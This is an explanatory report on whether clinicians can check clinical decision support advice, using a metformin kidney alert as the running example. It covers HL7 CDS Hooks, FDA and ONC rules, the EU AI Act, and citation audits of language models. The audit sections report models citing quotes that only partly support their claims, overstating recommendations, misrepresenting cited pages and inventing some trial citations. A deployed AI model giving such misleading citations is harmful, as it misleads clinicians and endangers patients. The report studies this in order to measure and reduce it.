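# Can clinicians check AI recommendations? Sources, medication alerts and trust

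## What it takes to check a clinical recommendation

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient during care. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists encounter it mostly in the electronic health record, the program that staff use to keep charts and order drugs and tests. Some CDS appears only when a clinician asks for it. An alert is a CDS message that appears unrequested, and the clinician often has to respond to it before continuing work. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, list four possible triggers for an alert: a coded rule, an order, an entry in the chart, or the output of a predictive model. They distinguish alerts from bedside monitor alarms, which come from a sensor reading or a technical fault.

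This software is sometimes wrong, so it matters whether clinicians can check it. Verifiability is how far a clinician can establish, in the time available, that a recommendation follows from evidence and fits the patient. Under US law, the regulation of some CDS depends on a similar test. An unsourced recommendation, shown without the guideline, label or study it rests on, can still be correct, while a sourced one can be wrong, or right but unsupported by its source. Doctors can also make bad decisions when the advice is good and well sourced. Whether the advice is right, whether the source supports it and whether the final decision is right are therefore separate outcomes, and we can infer little about the others from evidence about one.

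Metformin, a common drug for type 2 diabetes, is a convenient example. The kidneys clear it from the body, so when they work poorly the drug builds up and raises the risk of lactic acidosis, an excess of lactic acid in the blood that can kill. Doctors judge kidney function by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which approximates how much blood the kidneys filter, in millilitres per minute per 1.73 square metres of body surface. A current US label, A-S Medication Solutions' *METFORMIN HYDROCHLORIDE tablets* (2026), has different rules for starting the drug and for continuing it. Between 30 and 45, the label recommends against starting metformin. If the eGFR of a patient already taking it falls below 45, the doctor should weigh the benefits and risks of continuing. Nobody with an eGFR below 30 should take the drug, including patients already on it.

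Suppose, then, that a doctor is about to sign a metformin order for a 68-year-old woman whose latest eGFR is 38.

### How the alert reaches the doctor

*CDS Hooks*, a specification from the health-data standards body HL7, sets out one route. The record system calls an outside decision-support service at fixed moments in the clinician's work, known as hooks. One hook is opening a chart. Another, defined in HL7's *Order Sign*, is when the clinician is ready to sign an order. The record system sends the service the draft order, the patient's identifier and any data the service requested in advance, which here would include the eGFR. The service should answer in about half a second, with one or more "cards" for the record system to display, or with nothing if it has no advice.

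Each card must include a summary of under 140 characters, one of three urgency levels (info, warning or critical) and a source. It may also include a suggested change to the order, a list of reasons for rejecting the advice, and links. If the card is not urgent, the record system may hide the details behind an extra click.

HL7 asks for the primary source of a card's guidance, but the only compulsory part is a short label. A web link is optional, and HL7 directs developers to use it for background on the organisation or data set behind the card. Links to material on the case in hand belong in a separate field, which is also optional. In one of HL7's sample cards, about lung cancer screening, the label is the name of the app that the card recommends. A developer could therefore follow the format without giving the doctor any source text to read. The length limit hardly justifies leaving that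 text out, since the relevant sentence of the metformin drug label is under 90 characters.

### Where the advice comes from

What could count as "the source" depends on how the software produces its advice.

Rule-based software applies if-then instructions that clinicians and programmers write together. *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems* describes how they turn clinical knowledge into rules, evaluate the rules and then validate them in clinical settings. One such rule might show a warning if the order is for metformin, the patient has no current metformin prescription and the latest eGFR is below 45. The source of that warning has two layers, the coded rule and the drug label behind it. Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, point out that people can inspect such rules by hand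 and reconstruct the whole path from input to recommendation. This is an advantage only for people with access to the code, and the doctor at the screen may see neither layer. The rule can also differ from the label. If the programmers leave out the condition about current prescriptions, the software will warn against "starting" metformin whenever a patient with an eGFR below 45 renews an existing prescription.

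*Designing Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSS)* classifies machine-learning models as systems that get their knowledge from existing clinical data and apply it to new cases. Hospitals have used them to predict sepsis, for example. Such a model might return a probability that the woman with an eGFR of 38 will develop lactic acidosis. That probability comes from the training data, perhaps many thousands of past records, and no passage in those records states the advice. Developers can publish which population the records came from, which measurements the model uses and how accurate its scores were for other patients. This information can help a doctor decide whether to trust the model in general, but it doesn't include a statement the doctor can compare with this patient's chart.

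A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from text and writes answers in ordinary language. According to *A roadmap for medical large language models*, it can work from free-text notes, which earlier rule-based systems could not. An LLM working alone generates its answers from patterns it learned in training. It generates references the same way, so a reference may be real or may be invented with a plausible title.

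Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) tries to fix this by having the LLM answer from documents that the system fetches for the question. In a design by Alu and Oluwadare, the software first translates the question into standard medical terms, because "MS" may mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis. It then searches a curated library in which every item is labeled with its authors, date, section and version. The LLM writes an answer from the retrieved texts and the patient's data and cites, for each claim, a retrieved passage that the doctor can open. The system logs every step.

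Alu and Oluwadare expect that this design would tie every statement to a known source, but they have not built the system, and they list the faithfulness of citations among its open problems. Colson and Ballard (2026), in *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education*, are more cautious about RAG in general. They argue that retrieval makes it easier to see where a text came from but cannot guarantee that the text is relevant, current, correctly interpreted or sufficient for the claim. Their caution seems right, because retrieving a document and drawing the correct conclusion from it are separate steps, and either can fail without the other.

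### One warning in five forms

Alerts that give the same warning about the same woman can differ greatly in how much they give the doctor to check. The alerts in the table are invented, but the rule is real. The times are rough guesses for an ordinary workstation with the chart already open.

| What the alert shows | What the doctor can check | How | Rough effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bare instruction:** "Do not start metformin." | Nothing directly; the doctor has to guess which fact set it off | Look through the chart for kidney, liver and drug-interaction problems, then look up metformin | Several minutes |
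| **Instruction with a reason:** "Do not start metformin. Reduced kidney function: risk of lactic acidosis." | Whether her kidney function is in fact reduced, and whether the reason makes medical sense | Open the laboratory results; look up the limit separately | Under a minute for the result, several for the limit |
| **Named guideline:** "Do not start metformin. Kidney function below the limit in the US label." | Whether the label exists and contains such a limit | Search for the label, find the current version and the kidney section, then open the results | Two to five minutes |
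| **Link to the document:** the same text, with a link that opens the label | The same points, without the search | Click, find the passage, open the results | One or two minutes |
| **Quoted passage with the patient's value:** "eGFR 38 on 2 October 2026. Label, February 2026: 'Initiation is not recommended in patients with eGFR between 30 to 45'" | Whether 38 falls in the range, and whether the passage covers the order | Read the alert; open the label if the wording is in doubt | Seconds, or a minute or so with the label |

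A reason helps because it directs the doctor to one laboratory result out of dozens. But it does not show what the limit for that result is. If the woman's eGFR were 52, the second alert would look just as sensible, even though the drug's label would not support it.

Naming the label and linking to it give the doctor the same information, but the link takes less effort to follow, which may determine whether a busy doctor looks. The kidney rules appear in several sections of the metformin label, including dosage, contraindications and warnings, so even a working link leaves some reading to do. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, built an alert close to the linked form for a prescribing simulator. It opened with a general warning, followed by the specific details and direct access to the medicine's entry in a standard Australian drug reference.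 The user could then remove the medicine, or keep it and give a reason.

The quoted passage is the quickest to check, but unlike the bare link, it can leave out the sentence the doctor needs, because a person or program has chosen what to show. In A-S Medication Solutions' summary of the kidney rules, the next line covers patients already on the drug: "Assess risk/benefit of continuing if eGFR falls below 45". If the woman has taken metformin for six years and the order is a renewal, her doctor needs that line, but the alert shows the one before it. So the quotation works best with the link beside it.

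### Four questions for the checker

Colson and Ballard advise splitting a recommendation into its separate claims before checking any of them, because a reader who has confirmed one claim tends to trust the claims around it too. The clinician then has four questions to answer about each claim that rests on a source.

**Does the source exist?** This is usually the easiest question to settle. A title search or a working link is enough, along with a check for whether the publisher has since corrected or retracted the document. A search can fail because the source requires a subscription, and Colson and Ballard warn that being unable to retrieve a source does not establish that the software made it up.

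**Does the text support the claim?** A citation supports a claim only if the cited text establishes it, not merely if it covers the same subject. For example, a section of the metformin label on imaging scans with iodine-based contrast dye tells doctors to stop metformin at or before the scan in patients with an eGFR between 30 and 60. An alert could cite that section for the claim that nobody with an eGFR of 55 should start metformin. Someone who checked only the subject would find the right drug, organ and document, and could miss that the section doesn't support the claim. Researchers have measured how often AI systems cite texts that don't support their claims. Colson and Ballard's scale has more grades than yes and no, because a source may support a claim only with a qualification or may not address it at all.

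**Is the source current?** On 8 April 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) changed the metformin rule. Until then the label had relied on the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. FDA (2016) required manufacturers to base the label on the eGFR instead, which also takes account of factors such as age and sex, and to widen the drug's use in patients with mildly and, in some cases, moderately reduced kidney function. An alert that still used the old rule could quote a real label word for word and be out of date. A label's date identifies the version but gives little indication of when anyone last reconsidered its contents. The metformin label of February 2026, for example, has the same kidney thresholds that the FDA announced in 2016. Colson and Ballard also consider place, since a rule may be current in one country and not apply in another, or may conflict with a hospital's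 own policy.

**Does it apply to this patient?** For the woman with an eGFR of 38, the doctor needs information that isn't in the label. The doctor has to know whether the order starts the drug or renews it, when the laboratory took the sample, and whether she was well at the time. It also matters whether she drinks heavily, has liver disease, or is due for a contrast scan this week. Colson and Ballard would add her goals and preferences, and whether she can manage the treatment.

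With a citation, a clinician can therefore answer at most the first three questions, and only if the link opens, the passage supports the claim and the version is still current. The fourth answer has to come from the chart and the patient. The last alert in the table helps a little with the fourth question because it prints a laboratory value next to the rule, but that value comes from the patient's record and is only one of several facts that matter.

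As Colson and Ballard write, agreement with a source does not by itself establish that a claim is true. In March 2016, an alert could have correctly cited the current metformin label for a patient to whom its creatinine rule plainly applied, and all four answers would have been yes. But the label was too strict. A month later, after reviewing the published studies, the FDA announced that some of the patients excluded by the old rule could take the drug safely.

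They also concede that the full procedure takes time, knowledge and access to the sources, and may be impractical in urgent care, which is why the effort column in the table matters. A pharmacist reviewing one difficult case can do a five-minute check, but that is hardly practical for a doctor who is admitting a patient and has twelve drugs to enter.

### What clinicians do with advice

Clinicians override an alert when they go ahead with an order despite it, and they may be right or wrong to do so. The doctor who weighs the risk and renews metformin for the woman with a steady eGFR of 38 has overridden the alert but followed the label. A doctor who dismisses the same alert without reading it may leave an identical log entry, because HL7's format makes the reason for an override optional. If the clinician ignores the card, the service that sent it receives no report.

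Alert fatigue is reduced attention to alerts after exposure to many, especially irrelevant ones. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019, last revised 2024), a primer on a US government patient-safety site, says that most alerts from electronic ordering systems are clinically unimportant and that clinicians are right to ignore them. But it adds that clinicians then ignore the critical ones too. For example, a doctor who has dismissed thirty borderline kidney warnings since morning might also dismiss the next one, for a man whose eGFR of 22 indicates severely reduced kidney function.

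Automation bias is the opposite error, in which people give automated advice more weight than it deserves and check less because of it. For example, a doctor might take the absence of an alert as proof that a patient's kidneys are fine and never open the laboratory results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that LLMs make this bias more likely, since fluent prose can convey more confidence than the content warrants, but the review found no direct test of this.

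Lyell and colleagues distinguish two errors that follow from the bias. In an omission error, the clinician misses a problem that the software did not flag. For example, another hospital measures an eGFR of 24, but the result never reaches the software, so no alert appears and the doctor signs the metformin order. In a commission error, the clinician acts on wrong advice from the software. For example, an alert still uses the old creatinine rule, and the doctor cancels metformin for a patient who could safely take it.

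Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Counting overrides cannot measure it. Doctors may override few alerts because the alerts are good or because they obey bad ones. They may override many because the alerts are useless or because they are too tired of alerts to notice the one about the man with an eGFR of 22.

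## What the law requires software to show clinicians

US law has no general rule that CDS must name the guideline or study behind its advice, but it gives developers a reason to let clinicians check that advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some CDS is not a medical device, so developers can sell it without FDA clearance or approval. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis of the advice for themselves.

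### The four criteria

The FDA explained how it reads this part of the Act in guidance of September 2022. McCarty (2026), in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance*, describes a record level of pushback against that version. The agency replaced it on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new text with a small correction on 29 January. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software escapes device regulation only if the developer intends it to do all of the following:

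1. work without acquiring, processing or analysing medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from monitoring equipment;
2. display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as studies and guidelines;
3. support or give recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease;
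4. enable that professional to independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional need not rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating an individual patient.

The metformin alert for the woman with an eGFR of 38 easily meets the first two. The FDA counts drug labels and a single laboratory result in the record as medical information, but it counts a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern.

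The fourth criterion is close to a legal test of whether doctors can check the software's advice, with two limits. First, a doctor may give the advice some weight, as long as the developer intends the decision to rest mainly on the doctor's own judgment. Second, the criterion concerns the developer's intent rather than the doctor's behavior. On that wording, software that shows a usable basis for its advice does not become a device because a busy doctor signs the order without reading that basis.

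### What the FDA wants developers to disclose

The FDA's recommendations for meeting the fourth criterion are not binding, and a developer may take another approach if it still allows independent review. The agency wants the software or its labelling (the written material that comes with the product) to state the product's purpose, intended users and intended patients. The software or labelling should also explain in plain language what data the software needs, how to obtain them and how good they must be.

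The developer should then describe how it built and tested the software. This includes the general method, such as an expert panel, a pooled analysis of trials or an AI model. Clinicians also need the results of any validation studies and enough detail about the underlying data to judge whether the patients in it resemble their own.

The last recommendation is that the output itself should give the clinician the relevant facts about the patient and flag anything missing or unexpected. For the metformin alert, that could mean showing the eGFR and warning that the software found no record of whether the woman already takes the drug. A developer can put almost everything else in a manual, which the doctor may never have open while signing orders.

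Software can base its recommendations on guidelines or studies if the clinician can identify, obtain and understand them. The FDA gives a guideline "with the date or version" as an example. In one FDA example that meets the requirement, software lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. It names the guidelines, shows how the patient's data match their criteria, and reports any expected data missing from the record.

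The FDA expects more when the software works directly from studies. In its example of software that passes, a program ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies. The program identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study (for instance, the number of patients and whether it was randomised) and points out which studies best match the patient. A similar program for depression treatments fails because, although it shows the clinician which patient data it used, it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the closest studies.

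Another example fails even though its algorithm was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, but the clinician can't see which data from the record the algorithm used or which variables drove its advice. The developer also doesn't say whether the training and validation data were independent.

It is less clear how this applies to LLMs. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not cover, although the FDA does mention AI techniques as one method a developer might have to describe. A RAG system that shows the guideline it retrieved, with the version, seems easier to fit into the fourth criterion than an LLM working alone.

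### Urgent decisions and automation bias

The FDA reasons that automation bias gets worse in urgent situations because the user has too little time to consider other information, so it considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is when it applies the fourth criterion.

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions counts as a regulated device, whatever it shows clinicians. An alert that detects sepsis or stroke from the patient's record is a device even if it quotes a guideline. Similarly, the FDA can leave software unregulated if it predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems, but it regulates software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

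In 2022 this limit was part of the third criterion. The FDA moved it to the fourth on 6 January 2026, and a correction on 29 January deleted a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. Covington expects little practical change and notes that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

### When the software gives only one answer

The third criterion favours software that offers options. The FDA says that software that issues a specific treatment directive replaces the clinician's judgment instead of supporting it. This was awkward for developers because sometimes only one option makes medical sense. *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, from the consultancy Hardian Health, lists a more relaxed approach to single recommendations among the three main changes since 2022.

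The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets all the criteria. For example, software might recommend a specific approved antibiotic after considering the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. This enforcement discretion is weaker than an exemption because the software is still legally a device, and the FDA could change its policy without any change to the Act. The fourth criterion still applies, so a developer can't give a single answer and withhold the basis for it.

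### Two metformin alerts under the FDA's test

The first example is an alert that quotes the metformin label beside the woman's eGFR of 38, links to the full label and says whether the software found a current metformin prescription. It would probably satisfy the fourth criterion if the developer also documented the intended users, the required data and the rule that triggers the alert. The FDA's list of non-device software includes a similar program, which flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin.

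"Do not start metformin" might still fail the third criterion. At an eGFR of 38, the label recommends against starting the drug but does not prohibit it, so the developer would struggle to argue that only one option is appropriate. "Consider an alternative to metformin" would be more likely to pass. The label does bar metformin for the man with an eGFR of 22, so "Do not start metformin" is easier to defend in his case. It resembles another of the FDA's non-device examples, a notice that a patient with asthma should not receive certain beta-blockers.

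If an alert contains only the words "Do not start metformin" and the developer discloses nothing else, the doctor can't review the basis for the recommendation. The software therefore fails the fourth criterion and is a device. The developer can still legally sell it if it meets the FDA's requirements for devices.

Many real alerts would fall between these two. Suppose the screen shows "eGFR 38: consider an alternative to metformin", and only the manual names the drug label and explains the rule. The doctor at the screen sees a recommendation without a source, but the developer could plausibly claim that it meets the fourth criterion, because the FDA accepts most of the disclosures in the software's labelling.

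### The US rule on source attributes

A second federal rule came closer to requiring a citation, but the government has decided to withdraw it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for electronic health records. The programme is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to participate in a Medicare programme that affects their payments.

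Under an ONC rule, HTI-1, certified software had to support "source attributes", which are facts about where a piece of decision support comes from. For tools that apply published evidence, HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists a bibliographic citation, the developer, the funding source and the release and revision dates. Users had to have access to a plain-language description, either directly on the screen, by drilling down or through a link.

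Developers had to disclose more about predictive tools, such as a model that scores the risk of sepsis. Mondaq's *ONC Steps Into AI Regulation* counts 31 attributes in nine categories, which became compulsory for certification on 1 January 2025. They covered topics such as intended use, training data, measured performance and plans for updates. People often call this set of disclosures a "model card". ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that the duty applied to predictive tools that a developer supplied as part of a certified product, including tools built by another company.

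In December 2025, ONC proposed to drop the model cards. It published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026, and the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the rule removes every source-attribute requirement for both evidence-based and predictive tools, as well as the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The requirement to provide a bibliographic citation is therefore removed too, although most of the debate was about AI. Developers may keep the disclosures, and hospitals can require them in contracts.

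ONC mainly argued that clinicians weren't using the information. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, developers had told the agency that most clinical users did not engage with it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post critical of the change, says ONC also argued that compliance costs discouraged investment and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

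The blog counters that the main readers were hospital committees, not doctors at the bedside. The committees used the attributes to vet a tool before buying it and could later compare its performance with the developer's promises. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and some made the same point. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians also objected that they would now have to vet tools themselves. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

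A developer that relies on the Cures Act exclusion must still give clinicians a basis they can review, so Nonalgorithmic slightly overstates the case when it also argues that the nondiscrimination rule is now the only federal minimum standard for many tools outside FDA device review. But the FDA doesn't have to confirm that the software meets this requirement before it goes on sale, so a hospital may have to check for itself whether the basis is adequate.

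### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that EU device law requires an outside body to assess. A simple if-then rule written by people, such as the metformin rule, would probably fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

Article 13, on transparency, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain the output. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. The design must also enable them to remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely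 on the system, which is termed "automation bias" in the article.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the AI Act itself lists as high-risk, such as triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

### Can clinicians check, or do they?

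None of these legal rules requires a citation for each claim. HTI-1 came nearest, but it required a citation only for the tool as a whole, so a program with forty dosing rules could comply without linking any of them to a passage. The legal rules also don't require developers to measure how often the cited text establishes the advice.

Developers don't have to prove that clinicians check recommendations. The FDA says that some developers may need usability testing to see whether their design meets the fourth criterion. Such testing can show that clinicians can find and understand the basis for a recommendation, but not how many look for it in routine practice.

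There are good reasons to keep the standard this loose. CDS recommendations can have many kinds of basis, and a rule that suited one would not suit another. The metformin alert can quote a drug label, but a predictive model has no such passage, and a clinician would learn more from its validation results. If the law required a reference for every statement, developers might attach loosely related papers to comply, and experiments suggest that citations can mislead. More disclosure can also make checking harder, which is why the FDA recommends putting the facts most important to the decision first and keeping further detail available.

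The objection is that showing the basis for a recommendation does not protect patients if nobody reads it. The FDA's examples of software that meets the legal test all assume that the professional will have "sufficient time and training" to assess the evidence. The agency seems to be concerned with how urgent the patient's condition is, not how busy the doctor is. Renewing metformin is not urgent, but a doctor with twelve drugs to enter may still give the alert only a few seconds. Experiments have also found that clinicians check less when software advises them, which is hard to reconcile with a legal test that depends on what they could have checked.

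ONC's reason for dropping source attributes supports this objection, because developers reported that few clinicians used the information when it was available. But the developers were paying to produce it, so they had an interest in saying so. The attributes also described the tool in general and contained nothing about the woman with an eGFR of 38, so her doctor had little reason to open them in the middle of an order. Low use of such pages is therefore weak evidence about whether clinicians would read one sentence of a drug label printed next to the patient's own result.

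## Whether cited sources support what AI systems say

Researchers use citation audits to measure how often a cited text supports an AI system's claims. When given the text of a guideline, most LLMs now quote it accurately, although some smaller models still don't. The more common problem is that the quote supports only part of the claim.

### How an audit works

Suppose an LLM writes this about the woman with an eGFR of 38: "Starting metformin is not recommended at this level, and patients should stop it if their eGFR falls below 30." After the sentence, it quotes the label's rule against starting the drug at an eGFR between 30 and 45. An auditor would check the answer in four steps:

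1. Split the answer into claims and drop any filler. Some auditors would count the example as one claim because it is one sentence, and others would count two. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* uses the finer split. In atomic fact-checking, software checks each single claim in a long answer against source text.
2. Find the citation for each claim. This is simple when a citation directly follows the claim and harder when five citations sit together at the end of a paragraph.
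3. Check that the quoted text exists. A program can search the label for the words. If the answer cites a whole document without quoting it, the auditor has to obtain the document and look for a relevant passage.
4. Judge whether the text establishes the claim. Here the quote covers starting metformin but not stopping it. An auditor who counts sentences would record one partly supported claim. An auditor who splits the sentence would record one supported claim and one unsupported claim.

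The stopping rule is in the label too, so the example is correct even though its quote falls short.

The fourth step takes judgment, and physicians' time is expensive, so auditors often give this step to a second LLM, called a judge, and compare its verdicts with people's on a sample. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), an early version of the SourceCheckup audit, reported that GPT-4 agreed with physicians 88% of the time. Two audits from 2026 found agreement of around 90%.

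### Fourteen models and four guidelines

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs can quote the exact guideline wording behind every claim, so that a clinician can check an answer without opening another document. The study used four US guidelines, on cardiovascular disease prevention (2019), high blood pressure (2025), cholesterol (2026) and diabetes (2026).

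An LLM wrote 222 questions from 74 subsections of these guidelines. For each subsection, it wrote a factual question, a short patient case and a question about how to discuss the topic with a patient, so the researchers knew that the guidelines contained an answer to each question. They gave all fourteen models the same retrieved sections so that differences in search could not affect the comparison. They told the models to answer in two or three short sentences, with a short word-for-word quote after each claim.

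The audit counted each sentence that made a clinical claim as one claim and credited a citation only to the claim just before it. A quote could count as exact even if it differed in formatting or marked an omission with an ellipsis. The table shows the percentage of each model's claims that passed each stage. The last column comes from a later search for missing evidence.

| Model | Has a citation | Has an exact quote | Quotes support at least part | Quotes support all of it | Supported after the search |
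|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 66.8 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100.0 | 96.5 | 96.1 | 60.3 | 92.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 59.2 | 91.2 |
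| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.0 | 94.5 | 93.6 | 36.4 | 86.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 92.1 | 90.2 | 88.5 | 36.3 | 81.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 66.1 | 55.2 | 50.7 | 21.1 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

Out of 100 claims by Claude Opus 5, a large model from Anthropic, 98 have a citation with a quote that matches the guideline. Those quotes fully support 37 of the claims and partly support almost all of the other 61. A program that checked only whether the quotes were real would therefore score the model at 98, even though a doctor relying on the quotes alone could fully confirm only 37 claims.

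Claude Opus 5's first score may have been slightly low by chance, because it scored 43 both times when the researchers repeated the test. GPT-5 mini had the best first score, 78, and scored 82 and 80 in the repeats. It is neither the largest nor the newest model in the table, so a hospital could not have predicted these results from a model's size or release date.

The audit eliminated many claims from three smaller models before anyone judged whether the cited sources supported them. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its citations at the end of an answer, where the audit credited them only to the last claim. Letting each citation cover up to five claims would raise the share of the model's claims with a citation from 50% to 86%. The stricter count still seems fair for judging whether doctors can check an answer, since a busy doctor would have to match the quotes at the end to the right sentences.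 Claude Haiku 4.5 often altered the wording of its quotes, and only 69% of them matched the guideline.

Developers can fix some citation problems with ordinary software. A program can detect a missing or altered quote and withhold the claim before a doctor sees it. But a text search can't detect when a real quote supports only part of the claim.

### Why quotes support only part of a claim

Claude Opus 5 made 401 claims that were accompanied by real quotes but not fully supported by them. Of these, 347 added something the quote did not mention. The model made a recommendation sound stronger in 40 claims, extended it to more patients in nine and presented an association as a cause in five.

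In one of the additions, the model advised counselling a pregnant woman about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. The quote supports the drug, dose and purpose, but not the starting time. A doctor who skimmed it could easily assume that it covered the timing too.

Long sentences explain some of the problem, because they contain more to support. Of Claude Opus 5's 645 claims with exact quotes, 335 had 35 words or more, and the quotes fully supported 28% of those, compared with 59% of its claims under 25 words. GPT-5 mini wrote far fewer long claims, but its quotes also fully supported more of its short ones (81%), so length can't explain the whole gap between the two models.

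The instructions also affected the results. Zhang and colleagues had asked for a "SHORT verbatim passage", which may have led some models to quote too little. When they asked instead for a passage that supported every point in the claim, the share of claims fully supported by the quotes rose from 37% to 54% for Claude Opus 5 and from 78% to 89% for GPT-5 mini. The quotes were about a quarter longer on average across the models. But the quotes still failed to fully support almost half of Claude Opus 5's claims.

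To check whether the models had invented the extra details, the researchers gave an LLM each claim with an unsupported addition, along with all the guideline text the model being tested had read. The LLM was asked to copy out passages that supported the claim, and a program confirmed that those passages existed. For Claude Opus 5, this search found support for 316 more claims, which raised the share of supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%.

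So in most cases the model had read text that supported its claim but had not quoted enough of it. This makes the 37% less worrying as a measure of how often the model made claims up. But the quotes were supposed to save doctors from opening the guideline, and they would still have to open it to tell which claims it supports elsewhere and which belong to the remaining 15%.

The 85% is also less certain than the 37%, because people checked a sample of the LLM's verdicts on whether quotes supported claims, but Zhang and colleagues report no similar check on the search. They describe the test as close to a best case because every question had an answer in the guidelines. Models may do worse on real questions that the guidelines don't cover.

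### When the citation is a whole paper or web page

SourceCheckup examined a harder case, in which the model cites web sources and the reader has to find the relevant passage. The published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), audited seven LLMs' answers to medical questions. The framework uses an LLM judge to compare each statement with the sources the model cited for it, and doctors' independent assessments supported the results.

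*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises results in which the cited sources failed to fully support between 50% and 90% of responses, depending on the model. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

The percentages for whole responses look much worse because one unsupported statement makes a whole response fail. If each statement had a 90% chance of being supported, independently of the others, a response with seven statements would be fully supported less than half the time. The rate for statements is more useful to a doctor who wants to check one dose, while the rate for responses matters more to someone who plans to follow the whole answer.

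SourceCheckup tested models that are now old, but newer ones have similar problems when they cite whole papers. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited three models' answers to unsolved biomedical research questions. Nearly all the citations from two of the models were real, while the third, GLM-5.1, gave few citations and made up some of them, mostly clinical trial numbers. Of 4,649 real citations, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% didn't support it at all. A second LLM judge put that last figure at 10.6%. These rates may not apply to routine prescribing, since the questions were about research.

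Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, also examined whether the model had chosen a suitable kind of source. They put 11,200 questions from 28 online communities, on subjects from medicine to programming, to ten LLMs with web search. They downloaded the cited pages where they could and had an LLM rate 761,495 citations. The answer misrepresented the cited page in 30.6% of these citations, and 27.1% were to a type of source poorly suited to the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question.

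Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources for only 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented the cited page in 42.3%. A Claude Haiku model misrepresented the page in only 12.3% of its citations, but 30.1% of its citations were to unsuitable sources. For most of the models, the rate of unsuitable sources nearly doubled in high-stakes fields.

Seo and colleagues call all their rates conservative because many of the pages they could not download were on forums, which are often unsuitable sources. This is a good argument about suitability, but it is less clear why the missing pages would make the 30.6% figure too low, since a model can summarise a forum post accurately.

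They also found that most citations either fully supported the claim or did not support it at all, whereas Zhang and colleagues found mostly partial support. The results probably differ because Zhang and colleagues made each model copy a passage from text it was given, so the quote was unlikely to be unrelated to the claim. A model that can cite a page without quoting it can write a sentence from what it learned in training and attach a link on the same subject. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* cites a 2026 experiment by van Dort and Heuss that fits this explanation. They looked inside a RAG model and found that whether it attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

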